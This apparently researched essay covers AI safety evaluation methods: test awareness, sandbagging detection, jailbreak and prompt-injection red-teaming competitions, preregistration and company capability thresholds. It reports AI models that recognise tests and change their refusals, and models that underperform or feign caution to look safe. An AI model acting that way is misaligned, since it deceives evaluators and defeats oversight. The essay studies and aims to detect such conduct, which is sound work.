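Cost is seldom a good reason to leave guard items out. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, which together have over 12,000 short questions. Long agent tasks and human graders cost far more, but even then the developer can cut ordinary items before guard items.

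### Models that recognise the test

METR found that recent models are increasingly able to recognise alignment tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. An evaluator who searches a model's reasoning for remarks about tests can therefore miss a model that recognises a test without saying so.

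*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

It is harder to measure how much recognizing a test changes a model's refusals. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning in which Qwen 3 32B had remarked that it might be in a test, and had the model continue with or without that remark. When the model didn't mention testing in the continuation, it refused 44.9% of the time with the remark and 32.9% without it. This gap may overstate or understate the effect, because the model's behaviour determined which continuations fell into each group.

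Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The second result shows that models can become more cautious without being told about a grader. Both statements may have had this effect by suggesting that the answer mattered.

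The study also compared different measures of test awareness, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Evaluators therefore can't use a single measure of awareness to correct every safety score.

The choice of items affects how often models notice that they are being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models raised the possibility of a test less often in general research scenarios than in safety-related ones, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 raised it much less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Models can also recognize a test from its surroundings. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide clues about where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

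Efficient item selection could worsen the problem of models recognising tests. Suppose a request looks so artificial that strong models recognise it as a test and refuse, while weaker models don't notice and help. The item will appear to have high discrimination, so a program that selects for discrimination will tend to select it, even though it separates the models by how well they recognise tests. The developer could write a second version of each request in the style of real users and compare the refusal rates. If a strong model refuses only the artificial version, the developer should keep the realistic one.

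### Deliberate underperformance and silent changes

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately misrepresents itself in a test. It would fail a capability test on purpose, but on a refusal test it would refuse more than usual to look safe. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated sandbagging on a refusal test by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to the category of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

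They first checked whether each model's pattern of responses was plausible for its ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones looks suspicious even if its total is normal. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs with extra caution everywhere, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an honest but stricter one.

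A second check estimated ability again from 40 items and compared the result with the model's past ability. This check caught 84% of the runs with extra caution everywhere. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97% of each kind of run.

Such rates are less reassuring when sandbagging is rare. If five runs out of 100 involve it, the combined checks would catch nearly all five, but would also flag nine or ten of the honest runs, and possibly more, because either check can raise a flag. About two in three flags would be false. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but is weak grounds for accusing a developer of releasing a deceptive model.

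The developer would also have trouble using the second check in September, because a new model has no past ability to compare with. The developer would have to rely on the response pattern alone, which missed about two thirds of the runs in which the model was extra cautious everywhere.

The same data can reveal whether a company has changed the model behind an online service without saying so. This matters to outside evaluators who rerun an old model to link two suites. Comparing abilities estimated from 40 items could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had nearly equal abilities but still got different results on a median of 1,052 items, so evaluators can tell them apart by comparing results item by item.

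Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 16 services, using 500 items for each. The method correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models and did not distinguish between two services that appeared to run the same model. In another comparison, one service's results on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items differed from its results two months earlier. The researchers expected resampling to produce a difference of 2.0%. However, under that benchmark's grader, repeated results from the same service typically differed on 25% of items, so the evidence for a change may be weaker than the 2.0% suggests.

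The models in these experiments sandbagged only when a prompt instructed them to. A model that had learned to sandbag in training might vary its responses more carefully and be harder to catch. The checks also depend on item properties estimated from existing models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that future models will need new calibration. After a capability jump, an honest model could produce an unusual pattern of responses because the old estimates no longer fit.

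### Fixed attacks and fixed effort

A developer can compare models by running the same attacks on each of them. This makes the results easier to compare, but the attacks soon become outdated. The developer can instead let attackers devise their own attacks, with the same time, access and rules for each model. This keeps the attacks current, but the results depend on who carries them out.

Maple and colleagues use a fixed set, which they keep secret so that developers can't train on it. Even so, three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked. These systems may have been robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered requests. They may also have learned to refuse anything that resembles a known attack, in which case a new attack could still succeed.

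Security tests can stay in use long after they stop being useful. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of data sets for detecting network intrusions, which researchers used for over a decade although they were obsolete within two years. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers adjust to each defence.

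*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks reused unchanged worked on only a few percent of tasks, but that they worked on 79% on average when an automated attacker could revise them within a fixed number of attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't concentrate on the ones they expected to be weak.

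They then turned 2,679 successful attacks into a fixed set and tried it on all 13 models and two others. Only 44 of the attacks had originally beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, but these succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks are therefore like the hardest tasks in an item bank, and a developer preparing for a more robust model should keep as many of them as possible. A random sample of 100 attacks from the set would contain only one or two of them.

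A set can also be too hard. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark built from an earlier competition, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. The benchmark therefore could not distinguish between those agents, though it might distinguish between later ones. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models so that the set would not go out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

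A repeated competition doesn't attract the same attackers each time. In the one Dziemian and colleagues studied, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Five groups of attacks worked across several models and scenarios with little change, and four of those groups each came entirely from one person. If those four people don't enter the next competition, the models could look safer without having improved.

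Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates from different procedures are even harder to compare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an evaluator who allows one attempt per request reports a rate of 1%, while one who allows 100 independent attempts and counts any success reports 63% for the same model.

Evaluators can measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of doing this. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture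 yet* acknowledges.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated procedure against four models and estimated what finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the areas tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, like the one for a model that solves all 40 cyber tasks, and it applies only to this toolkit. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the toolkit did.

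The developer can separate a change in the model from a change in the team by having its attackers test the January model again in September. Suppose they needed 10 hours to get past its safeguards in January and need 40 hours for the new model, so the new safeguards look four times as strong. If the attackers have improved and can now beat the January model in 5 hours with fresh attacks, the new safeguards are eight times as strong by this measure. If a less skilled team has taken over and needs 30 hours for the January model, the new safeguards are only a third stronger. The time to a single success depends a lot on luck, so the developer should use several attackers who work independently.

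I would use both fixed and new attacks. The developer can run a small fixed set on every model, made up of the guard items and the attacks that beat its most robust earlier models, and spend most of its effort on new attacks under a preregistered budget. If the new model resists nearly all the fixed attacks but attackers need no more time than before to beat it, the developer has probably trained it to resist old attacks without making it much safer.

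## Preregistration and the choices it removes

Evaluators can settle many choices, such as the budget for attackers, in a preregistered plan before they see a result. The plan lets readers see whether each decision came before or after the data, though it can't stop a determined cheat.

### How far picking can move a score

Suppose a developer has ten equally good suites, each of which gives a score with a standard error of 2 points. If it runs all ten and reports the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average, because the largest of ten random errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero. If it wants its model to look less capable, it can report the lowest score, which will be about 3 points too low on average.

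Luck affects the score more when a suite has only 40 tasks. Suppose the September model has an 80% chance of solving each cyber task in a large bank. It would solve 32 out of 40 on average, so under the developer's rule it should go only to vetted customers. On a single random suite, it would score below the threshold of 30 about 16% of the time. If the developer could choose from ten random suites, it would find at least one with a score below 30 about 83% of the time. It could defend that suite as a fair sample of the bank, and every answer would be graded correctly.

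Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests, one for each topic, then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 - 0.95²⁰). Testing each topic at the 0.25% level brings this back to about 5%. But a reader who sees only the one striking topic doesn't know about the other 19, so can't make the correction.

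The best-known AI case comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues. It examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. The versions weren't identical, so part of the winner's lead was probably real. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

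Developers' reports still leave room for this kind of selection. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from the largest developers, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5, and found very little about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others and left them out.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Several groups had already recommended preregistration for AI evaluations, but without much detail on how to do it. PREP-Eval is a step-by-step protocol with six phases.

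1. Goals and objectives: the evaluators state why they are doing the evaluation, what they will measure and how precise the result has to be.
2. Evaluation design: they choose the methods, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. Project plan: they set the timeline and resources, ask others for comments, and then lodge the plan in a time-stamped repository.
4. Data collection: they run pilots and then the full test, and record any changes they make along the way.
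5. Data analysis: they explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review: they draw conclusions, explain every deviation from the plan and file the final report alongside it.

The evaluators can register the plan publicly or show it only to a trusted third party or review board. Carro and colleagues prefer early public registration where possible because it discourages covert "post-registration", which means registering a plan after running the study. If reviewers can demand changes to the plan, even small ones can cause problems for someone who has already collected the data.

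The protocol is fairly permissive. In phase 5, evaluators may adjust the analysis after a first look at the data, which is when cherry-picking becomes possible. Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the evaluators can explain clearly. The protection therefore depends on somebody comparing the final report with the original plan. A plan that only the developer can read does not protect anyone else, because they cannot make that comparison.

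PREP-Eval also doesn't cover how to use the results to decide whether to deploy a model. This is a large gap for a safety evaluation, because the developer could follow its analysis plan exactly and still argue afterwards about whether 31 solved tasks are too many. The developer therefore has to add its own pass rule.

### An entry for the 40 tasks

Here is what the developer could lodge in January, along with the choice that each line removes.

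| Field | Entry | Choice it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | The 40 cyber tasks in a sealed file; all tuning uses other tasks | Swapping in tasks that the model fails |
| Model version | The exact version intended for release, with its safeguards off; a later version needs a new run | Testing a weaker version |
| Tools | The harness that customers will get, the highest reasoning setting and a fixed spending limit | Using a bare harness to get a low score |
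| Attempts | Ten per task, and one success counts as solving it | Changing the standard afterwards |
| Grader | The January version of the program that checks for the hidden text | Switching to a stricter grader |
| Exclusions | The developer repeats a crashed attempt once; a task that still won't run counts as solved | Dropping tasks that the model solves |
| Pilots | Every model and setup already tried on these tasks, with the scores | Hiding earlier attempts |
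| Pass rule | Fewer than 30 solved: general release. 30 or more: vetted customers only | Moving the threshold |

The preregistered rule for attempts can matter more than the choice of tasks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at each of 40 tasks. It would solve about 36 tasks if one success in ten attempts is enough, about eight if it gets a single attempt, and probably none if the rule requires six successes in ten. The same model could therefore be released to everyone or only to vetted customers, depending on a rule that many reports mention only briefly.

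Exclusions need similar care. Suppose the model solves 31 tasks and the developer then drops four of those as unreliable. The count falls to 27, which is below 30, even though 27 out of 36 is 75%, the same share as 30 out of 40. If broken tasks count as solved, excluding them can never help a model qualify for general release. This rule is harsh on the developer, but it gives the developer a reason to repair its tasks before September.

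The January entry can't include some details, such as which prompts will get the best work out of a model that doesn't exist yet. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a compromise. The institute designs its evaluations, has them reviewed and drafts the reports before it sets up the model for testing, which it says amounts to preregistration. The plan covers the tasks, comparison groups, scoring, analysis and the kind of headline claims to expect. It also contains guidelines for elicitation, but not the final prompts or settings.

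The institute gives practical reasons for doing this, mainly to save work during a short testing period and leave time for quality checks. Its stated aims don't include letting outsiders check a report against the plan. Still, the institute's timing solves a problem with PREP-Eval, which Carro and colleagues consider poorly suited to very short timelines. An evaluator who has no time to write a plan during a week of access can write it before access begins.

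Leaving the final prompts open gives evaluators some freedom to steer the score. An evaluator who wants a low score can stop looking for better prompts. The developer can limit this by preregistering the effort instead of the prompts, for example 80 hours of tuning on other tasks by people whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

### When another run costs almost nothing

Preregistration comes from fields in which experiments are expensive. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vaccaro (2026) argues that behavioural experiments with AI agents need it more because they are cheap to run and leave researchers many choices. A researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. Studies with human participants also leave many choices, but recruiting and paying people limits how many researchers can try. Ordinary AI benchmarks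 are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and standard scores leave fewer choices.

Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question and other details that a researcher might reasonably choose. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could report that language models show anchoring like people do, show none or show the reverse. A researcher could also pick three models that agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

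The developer with the 40 tasks has fewer choices but still has many. Three harnesses, four reasoning settings, three rules for attempts, two graders and three ways to treat crashed runs allow 216 possible results. Only the 12 combinations of harness and reasoning setting need new runs, and the other choices only change how the same answers are scored. If a cyber task costs $3.26 per attempt, the median Ndzomga gives for software tasks, ten attempts at all 40 tasks in all 12 combinations would cost about $16,000. That is little compared with the revenue that may depend on a release.

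Under Vaccaro's template, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the limits on retries and computation, and the rules for handling refused or garbled answers. If a language model does the grading, they also specify its version and instructions. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Those who want to test several setups list them all in advance and report the results of each.

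This last rule suits safety evaluations. The developer could register six setups and apply its threshold to their highest score. The highest of several scores tends to be too high, as with the ten suites, but overestimating a dangerous capability errs on the side of caution.

The economist John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes a dollar and 30 seconds to run. Vaccaro replies that preregistration supplies the friction that cost used to provide. Researchers could instead publish their code so that anyone can rerun the experiment, but Vaccaro points out that this reveals only the version they chose to publish.

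Horton and colleagues' point is reasonable for public models and public questions, where a sceptic can try other versions over a weekend. It is much weaker before a release, when the model is private, the items are often secret, and outsiders can't rerun anything until after the release decision.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Most countries require researchers to register clinical trials in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials of heart treatments in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later.

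The timing alone doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, because standard care for heart patients improved over the same decades, which left new treatments less to add. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without a registered main outcome, the researchers in some of those trials could have presented that result as the purpose of the trial.

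The problem preregistration is meant to solve is well documented in psychology. Vaccaro describes a large replication project from 2015 in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeats found effects about half as large. Vaccaro also cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

The evidence on the effects of preregistration is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. It found no clear difference in the share of positive results or in effect sizes, though the preregistered studies usually had larger samples.

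One likely reason is that many researchers don't follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal. Only two had no deviations. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. Undisclosed changes often concerned the sample size, the exclusions or the statistical analysis, all of which have counterparts in the entry for the 40 tasks.

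The contrast is much sharper for Registered Reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone has the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of these papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. The gap is probably due in part to researchers often using the format for replications and other doubtful hypotheses. But these studies together suggest that a plan helps most when an independent person approves it beforehand and has a reason to check it afterwards, while a plan that sits unread in a repository may do very little.

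### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

A company's safety framework resembles a preregistered plan. The company publishes it with a date, names a dangerous level of capability and describes what it will do when a model reaches that level. But the company also writes the framework, interprets it and can change it.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Outsiders can therefore see each amendment but cannot vote on it.

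Until October 2024, the policy was closer to preregistration because it relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic then replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That month, it also disclosed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that it had already replaced the specified autonomy tasks in its latest evaluation without updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were stronger, and it may have been right, but readers had to trust its judgment because it disclosed the change only afterwards.

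Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a threshold and the company couldn't be certain the model was safe. One executive argued that it made little sense to bind only one company while its competitors raced ahead.

The hardest threshold to apply concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One of its two conditions requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI plausibly account for much of the increase. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had proven difficult to put into practice. The July version explicitly excludes steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

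The tests were becoming less able to rule the capability out. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Its risk report that month relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

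Anthropic stated in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was probably too high but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

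Outside assessments followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted material, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

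On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The difference could still matter, because under the policy Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold.

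The November decision followed the rule as written, because the word "expect" had been in the policy since at least July. It was also the cautious choice, since a company that waits to observe a doubling may react too late. But an expectation is very hard for outsiders to check, and the numbers leave a lot of room for judgement. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of its models grows ninefold a year at the baseline rate and 81-fold at twice that rate. A speed-up of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth, which nobody could reliably tell apart from 81-fold. Speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 would mean growth from about 17-fold to 729-fold.

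In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it on a technicality but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. That might lead to sensible decisions, but the threshold would have very little effect on them. Mowshowitz would rather companies honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

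A framework can deal better with tests that stop working if it states a default. Anthropic did something like this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Because it could no longer confidently rule out the research threshold, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the first of these, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The developer with the 40 tasks could adopt a similar default: if the September model solves all 40, the developer treats it as dangerous enough for the strictest safeguards until a harder test shows otherwise. The developer then bears the consequences of the uncertainty, which gives it a reason to write the harder test.

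### Secret pilots, leaked items and dead tests

A developer could secretly run pilot tests on its model, find a plan that gives the answer it wants and only then lodge that plan. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilots. A dishonest developer could still hide them, but it would have to make a false statement to do so, and colleagues or log files could provide evidence of the lie. AI evaluators also have a protection that most scientists lack, because they can lodge the plan before the model exists. A plan lodged in January can't be based on pilots of a model that finished training in August. This works best for outside evaluators, since the developer can test early versions long before anyone else.

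If plans are filed privately, a developer could file ten different ones in January and reveal only the one that turned out well, which would bring back the 3-point error of the ten suites. A registry can prevent this by showing how many plans each developer has filed for a model, even if their contents stay sealed.

Publishing the plan could also leak the items. To avoid this, the developer can keep the tasks sealed and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file of tasks. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the tasks. After the evaluation, an auditor recalculates the code to check that the file hasn't changed. This keeps the items from outsiders, but the developer wrote them and could still train on them. Only an outside body that holds its own items can rule out such training.

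The most important objection for a fast-moving technology is that a plan can commit evaluators to a test that is no longer informative, such as the 40 tasks once a model solves them all. Carro and colleagues, and also Vaccaro, reply that preregistration allows any change, as long as evaluators disclose it and label unplanned work as exploratory. The developer can therefore report the score of 40 out of 40, write harder tasks in September and report those results separately.

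That reply is enough for science, where a researcher can confirm an exploratory finding in a later study. A release decision may not wait that long, and after a capability jump the exploratory results may be the only informative ones. It seems reasonable to treat these results differently depending on whether they suggest more danger or less. If an unplanned test shows that the model can break into well-defended networks, the developer should act on it at once, because a false alarm causes a delay and a missed danger could do far more harm. If an unplanned test suggests that the model is safer than the planned test indicated, the developer shouldn't loosen any safeguards until someone has repeated the unplanned test under a preregistered plan.

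Unplanned tests are useful as warnings, but a developer whose planned test no longer works has no quick way to show that its model is safe. It would have to write a new plan and start again, unless the original plan included rules for changing it.

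## Rules for changing the plan without choosing the result

The developer can write such rules in January. Its plan might say that if the September model solves more than 90% of the tasks, the evaluators will open a set of harder ones that they sealed at the start. The results then determine which tasks the model takes, but this isn't cherry-picking, because nobody picks tasks after seeing the results. If a manager instead looks at the September scores and asks for different tasks, the request may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the manager would have made it if the scores had been different.

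Drug regulators set a similar limit. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, covers only "prospectively planned" changes, meaning those that the trial's protocol describes before the trial starts. It excludes changes that a committee proposes after unexpected interim results. It also excludes changes based entirely on outside information, so it doesn't cover responses to a pandemic or, by analogy, to a new kind of cyberattack.

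Planning for changes takes work. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies have objected that the draft guideline makes them justify adaptive trial designs more thoroughly than fixed ones.

### When the selection rule drops out

It may seem that a test whose items depend on the answers must give a biased estimate of ability. In IRT it usually doesn't. The probability of a whole test record, for a model of ability θ, is a product with two factors for each step:

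P(this item is chosen, given the earlier responses) × P(this response, given the item and θ)

If the choice of items depends only on recorded responses, the first factor doesn't contain the model's ability, θ, so it doesn't affect which ability fits best. The evaluators can therefore estimate ability as if they had fixed the items in advance.

This holds even if a person chooses the items, as long as they use only the recorded responses and the evaluators count every response. But people usually know more than what was recorded. For example, someone who picks website tasks after seeing the model fail to exploit websites in an unrecorded trial run has used extra information about the model's ability.

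The argument also depends on the statistical model being right. Suppose all the cyber tasks look equally hard, but the September model solves 90% of website tasks and 50% of password tasks. With 20 of each, it would solve 28 out of 40. If the plan instead starts with ten of each and takes the other 20 from whichever topic went better, the model would solve about 9 + 5 + 18 = 32. If the plan takes them from the topic that went worse, it would solve about 9 + 5 + 10 = 24. The two rules would give the same result on average if one trait explained all the responses. Here one rule leads to release only to vetted customers and the other to general release, even though the developer fixed both rules in January.

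A preset rule can also distort statistics other than the ability estimate. FDA's draft warns that picking the best-looking of several treatments partway through a trial makes the estimate of its effect too high on average. It also warns that changing a trial's size in response to early results can more than double the false positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. So a plan should specify both its rule and an analysis that fits the rule.

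### What each tool leaves open

Evaluators can leave room for change in several ways.

| Tool | Shift it handles best | Freedom that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional branch | A capability jump of roughly the expected size | Choosing the branches and their triggers |
| Held-back items | A capability jump, or a leak of the open items | Writing the items and judging how hard they are |
| Changes decided by people blind to the results | Broken tasks, outages and new threats | Guessing the results from what is already known |
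| Old and new suites side by side | A new harness, grader or set of tasks | Choosing which result to emphasise |
| Independent custodian | Leaks, and shifts that call for judgement | Choosing which model version to submit |

A conditional branch is a step that evaluators take only if a stated condition is met, such as a second round of tasks for models that pass the first. It adds little work when the condition isn't met, but it only works for changes that someone anticipated. The trigger should require evaluators to act without preventing them from acting sooner. For example, they must open the harder tasks if the model scores above 90%, but they may open them at a lower score if something worries them.

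Evaluators write and seal held-back items in advance, and open them only when a stated condition is met. Sealing protects the items from leaks until they are used. Once a model has attempted them on the developer's servers, the developer could have copies, so the evaluators should assume each sealed set works only once.

Opening the set also reveals something about the results so far. FDA's draft describes the same problem in trials that change size partway through, where anyone who knows the rule and the new size can work out the interim result. It suggests using rules under which a wide range of results leads to the same change, and keeping the details in a confidential appendix. A developer that wants outsiders to check its plan has to disclose the rule eventually, but it can publish a hash of the rule in January and the rule itself with the report.

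Blinding is harder in AI evaluation than in medicine. A trial's managers can look at pooled results for the drug and the placebo without learning which group did better. If the developer pools the results of its January and September models and reports 54 tasks solved out of 80, anyone who remembers that the January model solved 14 knows that the September model solved all 40. The people who decide whether a task is broken should therefore see the task, the grader and the crash logs, but no totals.

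When evaluators have to replace a suite, they can run the old and new suites side by side, which also gives them the shared results they need to link the scores. But a developer with two results can put the more favorable one in the summary, so the plan has to specify which suite's result counts for the release.

The custodian is an outside body that holds the sealed items, runs the draws and keeps the log. Clinical trials use an independent data monitoring committee for a similar purpose. Under FDA's draft, committee members should have no conflicts of interest and no other role in the trial. A custodian can use judgement when no rule fits, but then readers have to trust the custodian.

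### Looking at the results more than once

Evaluators also choose when to stop. Suppose they compare two models' refusal rates halfway through the test and again at the end, each time at the 5% significance level, and announce a difference if either comparison shows one. If the true rates are equal, the evaluators will wrongly announce a difference about 8% of the time. This is less than the nearly 10% expected from two independent comparisons because the second includes the data from the first. With five equally spaced comparisons, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%.

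In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter level at every look. A level of about 2.9% for two looks, or about 1.6% for five, brings the overall error rate back to 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires much stronger evidence at early looks than at later ones. With two looks, it uses about 0.5% at the first and 4.8% at the last, so looking early makes the final threshold only slightly stricter.

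Both methods fix the number of looks in advance. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, lets evaluators add or move looks during the test, as long as the results so far don't influence when they look. Before the test, they fix a schedule for how much of the 5% they may use by each point. If the schedule rises evenly, they may use 1.25 percentage points by the time a quarter of the data is in and 2.5 by halfway.

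An anytime-valid test removes that last condition. Its error rate holds however often the evaluators look and whatever makes them stop. The usual construction is a series of bets. Suppose the January model complied with 10% of harmful requests, and the evaluators want to know whether the September model complies with more. They start with one unit of imaginary money and draw requests at random from a large bank. Each time the model complies, the money doubles. Each time it refuses, they keep eight ninths of it. If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

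0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the money doesn't grow on average. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 units to one in 20. If the model complies with seven of the first 20 requests, the money reaches 2⁷ × (8/9)¹³, or about 28 units, and the evaluators can stop and conclude that the rate has risen.

The betting test's flexibility means it needs more evidence. If they had committed to exactly 20 requests, five compliances would have been enough for significance at the 5% level. With the betting test, five compliances leave them with only 5.5 units, so they have to continue testing.

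AI researchers have begun to use such tests. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how soon several betting methods stop. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of whether AI models understand price charts, uses a betting test because the result remains valid even if the evaluators stop because "the budget ran out". It bets on whole independent episodes, because the scores within an episode are related. Evaluators with four hidden texts on one server should likewise place a single bet on the whole server.

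An anytime-valid test doesn't protect against every choice. An evaluator who runs ten of them and reports only the one that reached 20 units is still cherry-picking. Changing the requests can also break the guarantee. If attackers see early refusals and switch to harsher requests, the model may comply with more than 10% of those even though its compliance rate on the whole bank hasn't changed.

### Reusing a hidden set

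Developers also look at results repeatedly when they improve a model. They tune it on open items, check it on hidden ones, change something and check again. After enough rounds, the hidden items are no longer a fair test, because the developers have kept the changes that happened to do well on them.

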